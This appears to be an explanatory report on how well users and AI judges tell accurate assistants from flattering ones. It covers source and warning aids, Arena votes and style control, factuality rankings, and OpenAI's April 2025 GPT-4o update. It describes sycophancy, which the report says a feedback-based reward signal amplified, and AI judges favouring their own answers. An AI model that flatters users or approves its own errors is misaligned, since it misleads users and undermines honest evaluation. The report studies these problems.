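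The kind of question probably matters too. People have more reason to want approval when they describe a quarrel with a friend than when they estimate a stranger's tax bill, where a correct answer matters more to them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult the chatbot on tasks that had a right answer than on moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm in areas closer to people's identity, such as politics and personal conflict. The employee's question about the spare room falls between these cases, since it has a right answer but the employee would like it to be yes.

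Where users did penalise extra sycophancy, the effect was small. Conlon and Schwardmann ran both versions of the chatbot on GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it used GPT-5.2, while the more sycophantic instructions made them only 1.5 points less likely to do so. A company that released a better model and made it more flattering at the same time could therefore still gain users.

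## Experiments on aids to judgement

Many assistants have features that could help users catch mistakes, such as links to sources or warnings that answers may be wrong. Such a feature helps people find the more accurate model if it helps them tell wrong answers from right ones, but not if it only makes them more suspicious of every answer.

Suppose people accept a share A of right answers and a share B of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. The gap they see between two models' accuracy is then the true gap multiplied by A − B. If people accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a five-point gap looks like a one-point gap. A warning that lowers both rates by ten percentage points doesn't change this, but an aid that lowers only acceptance of wrong answers, to 50%, makes the gap look like two points.

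### Sources and explanations

Kim and colleagues gave each of their 308 participants eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered all eight, four of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

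| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without any aid, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Sources helped by raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones, but participants still agreed with right answers only 5.2 points more often than with wrong ones. At that rate, if one model were five points more accurate than another, users would agree with it only about a quarter of a point more often.

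Explanations raised agreement with both correct and incorrect answers, which can still help someone who uses an accurate assistant. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, explanations alone would have raised the share of questions they got right from about 63% to 72%, and sources alone would have raised it to 69%. So the aid that helps users answer the most questions correctly with an accurate model may not be the one that best helps them choose that model.

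Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may be partly because people who open links are more careful anyway. Most of those who opened a link still answered incorrectly, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

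Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. In the Brazil example, it answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Users also lose this clue if training makes a model's arguments more consistent but no more accurate, as seems to have happened in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

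Questioning the assistant helped less. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer three questions with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Warnings and search results

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a general warning lowers trust in all answers equally, as one might expect when it doesn't identify the wrong ones. In the study, 419 people each rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were correct, a third had minor fabrications and a third had major ones. For instance, the Sun seen from space was white in the correct answer, pale violet in the one with a minor fabrication and neon green in the one with a major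 fabrication. Half the participants saw a warning under each answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested web search as an aid, using similar answers from three newer models. Among the 560 participants, one group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third ran a search for each question. The table shows the average accuracy ratings in both experiments, on a scale from 1 to 5.

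| Experiment and group | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning experiment, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning experiment, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Search experiment, answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search experiment, results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Search experiment, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without lowering those of correct ones, presumably because people read more carefully. Its effect was modest, widening the rating gap between correct answers and those with minor errors from 0.69 to 0.87 points. The effect may be weaker in everyday use, where the same warning appears under thousands of mostly correct answers. The paper also cites news research in which warnings reduced trust in genuine stories.

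Search results had a larger effect. They roughly doubled the gap between correct answers and minor errors, from 0.32 to 0.62 points, and the gap reached 0.74 when people searched for themselves. About nine in ten results contained a correct answer, which probably explains why searching helped here but not in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, who picked wrong answers that were common online.

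Both groups with search results also rated the model itself lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 for the group without them. Since two thirds of the answers contained errors, the lower rating was closer to the truth. But if two models are equally accurate and only one appears beside search results that expose its mistakes, users may conclude that it is worse.

### Several answers to the same question

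Users can also ask a model the same question more than once and see whether its answers agree. In an experiment in *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 people said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each naming either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany.

When the passages all named the same country, 54 of the 57 people who had answered differently switched to it, including 18 of the 19 who had been right. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, the share who switched to the majority answer was 71% when the majority was right and 69% when it was wrong, compared with 95% in both cases when the passages were unanimous.

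Contradictions therefore made people more independent of the AI without making them better at telling when to follow it. The samples were small, with only 16 people in one group, and everyone answered the same question. After adjusting for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, Lee and colleagues did find that contradictions helped people understand the passages. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, and the unadjusted scores were about the same.

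Participants also thought less of the AI's abilities when its answers conflicted. This is reasonable, but it favours models that repeat the same mistake, as GPT-6.2 Astra mostly did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Statements of confidence

Wording that matched a model's internal confidence helped people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. But *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models are poor at expressing that confidence in words.

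Displaying uncertainty separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared plain answers with three kinds of uncertainty display, from marking small pieces of text to rating the whole answer. All four groups were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but the displays didn't increase this difference. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which highlighting uncertain text led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

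Warren and colleagues' experiment had 5,151 participants, who each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence rating with it, such as 85% or 30%, and others saw icons for its sources. Both slightly affected how people judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever came with them. Since each person saw only one answer, nobody could learn how reliable the ratings were.

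People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Even users who understand the ratings can't use them to compare two models without knowing how often each model's "85%" answers are right.

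### AI fact-checkers

Users can ask another AI to check an answer instead of judging it themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) studied this with political headlines in two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated how much they trusted eight headlines on a five-point scale, then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web, and began its answers with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

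| Headline | Average change in trust, right verdict | Average change in trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the type of headline, so they usually moved people's trust in the right direction. But a wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a right one increased it. Participants were less swayed when a chatbot labelled a false headline true. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments and in true headlines in the first.

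The benefit therefore came mainly from the checker's accuracy. An earlier experiment used a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), that version identified 90% of false headlines but was unsure about 65% of true ones and called another 20% false. The paper also reports that ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones.

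*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help, while passages retrieved from other sources were a safer aid. This fits Kim and colleagues' results for explanations and sources.

In He and colleagues' second experiment, participants chose between two fact-checking chatbots, one drawing on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, after seeing examples of the outlets. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate. Participants had no accuracy figures, so political agreement was one of the few clues available. A similar clue led participants in *'Identify the Expert'* to choose the Populist.

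### AI judges that favour their own answers

Researchers and companies also use models to grade large numbers of answers. These AI judges could rank models for users without anyone having to read the answers, but Arena (2026) reported in September that they choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose those answers. If that figure is a ratio, a model whose answers people chose in 40% of comparisons would choose its own answers in 68%.

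Some of this difference could come from mistakes in the human choices. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that strong models may favour their own answers because those answers are better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it, which can look like favouritism. They estimate that accounting for this could remove 89.6% of the error in measurements of self-preference.

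If an assistant's answer wrongly states that salaried employees can deduct part of their rent, and the user asks a second copy of the assistant to check it, the copy will probably approve the mistake. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* discusses why: a model evaluates an answer by, in effect, answering the question again, and two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do.

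Presentation can sway AI judges as well as people. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's guidance that they may favour longer or better-formatted answers, miss incorrect ones, and give higher scores to related models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested five judges and found that most of their bias concerned style, usually a preference for formatted text over plain prose. The judges differed more on length. Three preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. Combining different judges might therefore cancel out some of the length bias, but it would reduce the formatting bias less.

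### Judging the checker

Someone who asks a second model to check the first still has to decide whether to trust the second. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and the checker approves 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. An approved answer is about 97% likely to be right. But if the checker approves 90% of the wrong answers, as a copy of the same model might, an approved answer is only about 90.5% likely to be right. The user sees the same approval in both cases, and a user who asks a third model to check the second must decide whether to trust the third.

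This regress does little harm if the checker's errors are mostly independent of the assistant's and someone has published a reliable record of how often the checker misses mistakes. Testing a checker on thousands of questions is too much work for any single user, but an organisation can do it once for everybody.

A checker with these qualities can rank models correctly even if it misses many errors. But a checker related to the worse model may miss more of that model's errors and rank it first, as a biased user might.

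A public record also has to measure the right thing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) studied AI-written Community Notes, which are fact-checks attached to posts on X, and concluded that AI can write notes at scale that a diverse group of users rates as useful. Anyone can inspect this record, but it measures how useful the raters found the notes, so it depends partly on the lay judgement that a checker is supposed to replace.

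Published model rankings raise the same question, including Arena's newer ranking by factual accuracy. If a company tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck. If five versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of five points, the highest score will be about six points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in.

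The regress is most harmful when users pick a checker because it agrees with them, or rely on its record in a different subject. A model's score in mathematics is weak evidence of whether it will catch a mistake in tax law. For the employee with the spare room, the tax office's own page is a better final check than a third or fourth assistant, if the page covers salaried workers and the employee reads it.

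## Votes between anonymous models

The best-known public record of how AI models compare comes from ordinary users' votes on the site Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site, which began collecting votes in April 2023. According to Arena, it had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes by June 2026.

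Hiding the models' names stops voters from relying on a company's reputation. But voters bring their own questions, and nobody asks them to check the answers, so a vote records which answer someone liked better, for whatever reason.

### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

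1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. Suppose model X beats Y in 75 of 100 votes, and Y beats Z in 60 of 100. X's odds against Y are 3 to 1, which puts it 191 points above Y, and Y's odds against Z are 1.5 to 1, which puts it 70 points above Z. The formula multiplies the odds, so X should beat Z at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if no one has compared them directly. Real votes never fit perfectly, so Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the actual votes as likely as possible. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

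*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined pairs of related models, such as two versions from the same company, and found that the formula's odds for them are too close to even, by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. Correcting this would raise a predicted 55% chance of winning by only about half a percentage point, and it hardly changes the ranking.

The ratings at the top are very close. IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Arena's overall ranking for 16 to 22 November, when Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. The formula gives Gemini 4 Carbon's expected share of votes against some of the models below it.

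| Opponent's position | Opponent's rating | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1520 | 51% |
| 3rd | 1513 | 52% |
| 10th | 1501 | 54% |
| 22nd | 1488 | 56% |
| 29th | 1482 | 56% |

Detecting the seven-point gap between the top two models from direct votes alone would take about 19,000 votes, at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Even if the gap is real, users would prefer the second model's answers almost as often as the first's.

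### When two votes decide the leader

When two models have close scores, a few votes can change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the votes that most influence a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4.

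In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Upsets like these affect the fitted rating most because it depends on how far each result is from the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win counts 0.05 in its favour and a loss counts 0.95 against it. In MIT's *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that some of these voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

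Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, but the program searched for the votes whose removal would do the most damage. A basketball ranking was also sensitive to a few results, as the same method changed the top team by removing only 17 of 109,892 games. Of the AI rankings that Huang and colleagues tested, MT-bench was the hardest to change. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 expert judgements to get a new leader. Its 80 carefully designed questions may explain this, but it also compared only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

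Votes between two models have the advantage of staying comparable over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner stayed flat. Individual voters became harder to please, and later newcomers were stricter from their first vote, probably because everyone had got used to better models. So someone who complains that an assistant has got worse may have raised their own standards, while still ranking two assistants as they did before.

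### Style control

More votes and steadier voters don't help if most people share a liking for something other than accuracy, such as length. In August 2024, the group that then ran Arena introduced style control, an adjustment it explained in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

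log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × length difference.

Strength is the rating on a different scale, where one unit equals about 174 rating points. The length difference is A's length minus B's, divided by their total length, so an extra 20 words matters more when the answers have 20 and 40 words than when they have 500 and 520. The software rescales these differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, then estimates c and all the strengths together. It can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because a model that usually writes the longer answer sometimes writes the shorter one, and the votes include those cases.

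LMSYS estimated c at about 0.25. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer by this measure. A's log-odds of winning are 0.41, and length accounts for 0.25 of that. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a 54% win rate, so style control would cut A's lead from 70 rating points to 27. Lists, headings and bold text had much smaller effects than length. When LMSYS controlled for all four, the small model GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, while the larger Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

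These changes don't show that the adjusted ranking is better. Style control removes the effect of whatever goes along with length, including real improvements in the answer. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more likely to be right.

### A test of style control in France

If style control mainly removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should match other measures of ability more closely. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this with data from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed 137,293 votes with a clear winner in French-language conversations, measuring only the text on the screen when the person voted.

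Researchers found that answers with more bold text won more often, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and for other features of its style. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even match into about 53 to 47. Variety of vocabulary had a somewhat stronger link, at 17% higher odds. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, so longer answers don't automatically score higher or lower.

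When people voted after a single question, more bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning. When they voted after two or more questions, it went with only 3% higher odds. The link with varied vocabulary hardly changed, falling from 16% to 14%. This difference may arise because people can see bold text at a glance but notice varied vocabulary only by reading. People who have seen more of a model may rely less on superficial signs. But those who asked more questions chose to continue, and they may have been more careful readers or had different questions from the start.

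Zilinskas and colleagues found a positive link between bold text and votes in every subject they examined. The estimates were highest for politics (64%), law (44%) and health (36%), and lowest for education (15%). People often can't check answers about law and health, so they might rely more on appearance in those subjects. However, some of the subject groups were small, and their order could be due to chance.

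On Compar:IA's public ranking in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. To find out whether rankings with or without style control were closer to ability, the researchers compared their own rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation for the 38 models they could match, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

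| Compar:IA ranking | Correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.72 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.70 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that voters and the index would put two randomly chosen models in the same order about three times out of four. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with each of six other benchmarks. All these differences could be due to chance, but none suggests that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to capability. The correlations may have fallen partly because better models also format their answers more, so the adjustment removes some of the credit they deserve. The comparison left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large moves were improvements.

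### How much accuracy counts in a vote

Rankings of whole models can't show whether people vote for the more accurate of two answers. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, examined this directly, using 128,317 English-language comparisons on Arena, involving 105 models, from summer 2024 and from April to July 2025.

An AI judge, GLM 5.2, read each prompt with one answer and scored the answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. A 10 meant every verifiable claim was correct, a 6 or 7 allowed a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 meant the answer was fundamentally wrong or made up. For example, the judge gave a 5 to an answer that had the right dates for China's college entrance examination in 2023 and 2024 but included the false claim that it usually falls on the last weekend of June.

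Fradkin and colleagues then fitted a choice model, a standard tool in economics for working out what people value from what they choose. It gives each answer a utility,

utility = style + model − w × L(s) + chance,

and assumes that the voter picks the option with the highest utility, including the option of rejecting both answers. The style term covers 13 features, such as length, tables and emoji. The model term covers anything else that people like or dislike about a particular AI model's answers. L(s) is the loss from an accuracy score of s instead of 10, and w is how much the voter cares about accuracy. The researchers let w and the tastes for style vary from voter to voter, and let both depend on the prompt.

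Accuracy had the largest effect on choice, but mostly because people avoided very inaccurate answers. The table uses the estimated losses to show how often an average voter would choose a perfect answer over a less accurate one from the same model in the same style.

| Score of the less accurate answer | Perfect answer wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 2 | 87% |

An answer with an accuracy score of 7 beats one with a score of 3 73% of the time. But only about 15% of answers scored 3 or less, while 65% scored 8 or more, so most votes involve small differences in accuracy, which have little effect on which answer wins. In the raw votes, without any modelling, the answer with the higher score won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

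By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. Judging by the lengths of the answers, that is probably about three times as long. By these estimates, an answer that scores 7 would win slightly more than half the votes against a perfect answer a third as long.

Voters' tastes in style differ a lot, which limits how far those tastes can distort a ranking. About 46% of voters dislike emoji and 42% dislike tables, so votes for and against these features partly cancel out. But only 9% prefer shorter answers, so the preference for longer ones is much closer to a shared bias.

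Suppose again that one model is right 90% of the time and the other 85%, with independent mistakes, and that right answers score 10 and wrong ones 3. If their styles are the same, the better model wins about 51.4% of votes, a lead of about ten rating points. The estimates above imply that the worse model could cancel that lead by writing answers about a fifth longer. This assumes that length itself wins votes, but some longer answers probably win because they are more complete.

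### Voters who ignore accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, assuming that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, their model fitted equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. A version with three types of user fitted better than either. In it, 35% of users put almost no weight on accuracy, 48% put about a fifth of the average weight on it, and 17% put more than five times the average. That last group accounts for roughly 90% of the total weight on accuracy.

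The same person may belong to more than one of these three groups. The data rarely link one person's votes over time, so someone who ignores accuracy when asking for a poem but cares about it when asking about a medicine would look like two voters. Votes do vary with the type of prompt. For prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, a perfect answer's share of the votes against an answer with a score of 7 falls from 57% to about 54%.

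If most voters ignore accuracy but their preferences cancel out, the minority who care about accuracy will decide how the models rank. But if most of the voters who ignore accuracy prefer longer answers, the ranking depends on how much the models differ in both length and accuracy.

Giving people what they like can also lead them to less capable models. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that uses each user's tastes to pick the answer they would like best from ten models. In the simulation, users preferred that answer to the one from the most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time. But the models the service picked averaged 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real users took part, and most of the ten models were older than the ones people use now.

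### Comparing voters with experts

AI judges make mistakes, so researchers have also asked people to check the votes. Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine.

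The original voters agreed with these experts 73 to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger. Against Llama 2, voters preferred it 81% of the time and one of the experts did so 89% of the time. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time, and the voters and this expert agreed 73% of the time. In the other three comparisons between voters and an expert, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. These calculations ignore ties. The votes still put the models in the right order, but they showed a smaller lead for GPT-4 Turbo than the experts' judgements did,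 as one would expect if voters miss some errors more or less at random.

Models are harder to judge when their abilities are more similar. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. In a check of 100 votes, users agreed with experts 68% of the time when there was no tie, compared with 50% for random votes. Miroyan and colleagues note that some disagreement is natural, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted.

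They also found that people preferred answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. An AI system checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The number of irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as well as the number of supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people opened links in only about a quarter of cases. Answer length affected votes about half as much when people were looking up a fact as it did overall.

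The harshest assessment comes from Surge AI, which examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan is almost twice as large. Surge AI concludes that voters skim for two seconds and reward confident, well-formatted answers.

Surge AI sells ratings by experts, so it benefits if people distrust free votes. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, or whether it counted ties. If it counted only votes with a winner, 52% disagreement would be no better than tossing a coin. If its judges could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", two people clicking at random in the usual proportions would disagree about 71% of the time, so 52% would be clearly better than chance. The cake pan example shows that voters sometimes reward an obvious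 error, but the 52% figure can't show how often.

### Arena's factuality ranking

In July 2026, Arena began measuring accuracy with an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checks. Its software takes a random sample of comparisons and breaks each answer into claims. It keeps only claims that someone could check on the web, such as a president's age, and discards others, such as whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it's true. Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.

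Each answer's score is the average probability for its claims. If these averages are t_A and t_B, the result of the comparison for A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T)),

where Arena sets the constant T so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. A much more truthful answer therefore counts almost as a full win, and a slightly more truthful one as little more than half. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the result is a tie when they are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false. A model can't lose on factuality by saying nothing, but it will probably lose votes.

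Arena then fits a single set of ratings to both kinds of result, weighting votes at 75% and factuality at 25%. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against B but averages 40% on factuality. The combined result is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, which cuts A's lead from about 70 points to 35. The fact-checks matter most where the votes are closest. Among the leading models, where the votes might be split 51 to 49, A would lose its lead by averaging less than 47% on factuality.

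Arena's software checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. On the main text ranking, 87% of the claims were true, and answers made five claims on average. If errors were spread evenly, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The actual share is probably lower, because errors probably cluster in certain answers. Claims about law and government were the least accurate.

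Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' popularity and their factuality. As Arena gave factuality more weight, most of the top models lost points. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. OpenAI was the only company whose main models had become steadily more factual as well as more popular.

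Models at the top of any ranking tend to do less well on a second measure that is only loosely related to the first, just as the best student in history is unlikely to be the best in physics too. Because popularity and accuracy are only weakly correlated, this pattern would appear even if nothing that made models popular also made them less accurate, so it doesn't show that the top models became popular by sacrificing accuracy.

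The fact-checks also measure something narrower than most people want from an assistant. Arena calls its own checking "very pedantic" in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), and notes that a detailed answer that is 90% true is often more useful than a very short one that is entirely true.

### Why the three studies seem to disagree

The French votes matched capability quite well, the votes in Fradkin and colleagues' study favoured accurate answers moderately, and Arena found only a weak link between popularity and factuality. These results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. The Epoch Capabilities Index reflects how many hard problems a model can solve, while factuality is the share of a model's claims that are true, whatever the question. A capable model may attempt questions that a weaker one avoids, or add details that please voters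 but are sometimes wrong. The two are still related, as Fradkin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between benchmark scores and average answer accuracy across 106 models.

The range of models also matters, because a ranking can separate strong models from weak ones well but order the top ten poorly. Compar:IA's ranking runs from very small models to some of the strongest, and voters can easily tell those apart. Arena's findings about lost points concern the leading models, which are much more alike. If the models covered only a third of the original spread in capability, a correlation of 0.72 would fall to about 0.33, even if people voted the same way.

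Two of the three studies also rely on AI to decide what is true. Fradkin and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of the answers. The two judges put 81% of answers in the same broad group (low, middle or high), but the second agreed with fewer than half of the first one's middle scores. Random errors by the judge make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are, because some votes that seem to favour the worse answer favour the better one. Errors that voters and judges share make voters look more sensitive than they are, because a vote for an answer with a convincing false claim that both miss is counted as a vote for accuracy. The benchmarks in the French study avoid this problem because they have known answers, but they test questions that few users ask.

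Fradkin and colleagues also studied single votes, while the other two studies compared whole rankings. Only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores is between models, and the rest is between answers from the same model. A vote therefore mostly reflects how well each model happened to do on one question. This luck averages out over many votes, so a ranking can track accuracy better than the 58% figure suggests.

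Finally, voters choose to take part. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Such people probably know more about AI than most users and are quicker to spot its typical mistakes. They may also ask questions they already know the answer to, to see how the models do. But they lose nothing if an answer is wrong, unlike someone about to file a tax return.

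## What user feedback has done to deployed assistants

Experiments and arena votes show what people prefer when a researcher or a website asks them. A few public cases show what happened when companies let users' reactions shape a real product. These cases need careful reading because several things usually changed at once, much of the evidence comes from the company itself or from unnamed employees, and the public mostly heard about them because something went wrong. One case can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is.

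### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such a model on several reward signals at once, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

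A small change in the weight of one signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the company multiplies the thumbs score by w and adds it to the main score, the honest answer gets 0.8 + 0.6w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.9w. Training favours the honest answer until w exceeds 1/3, then favours the flattering one. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

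The standard tests looked good before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions.

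OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them too much. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

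*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the answers of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing.

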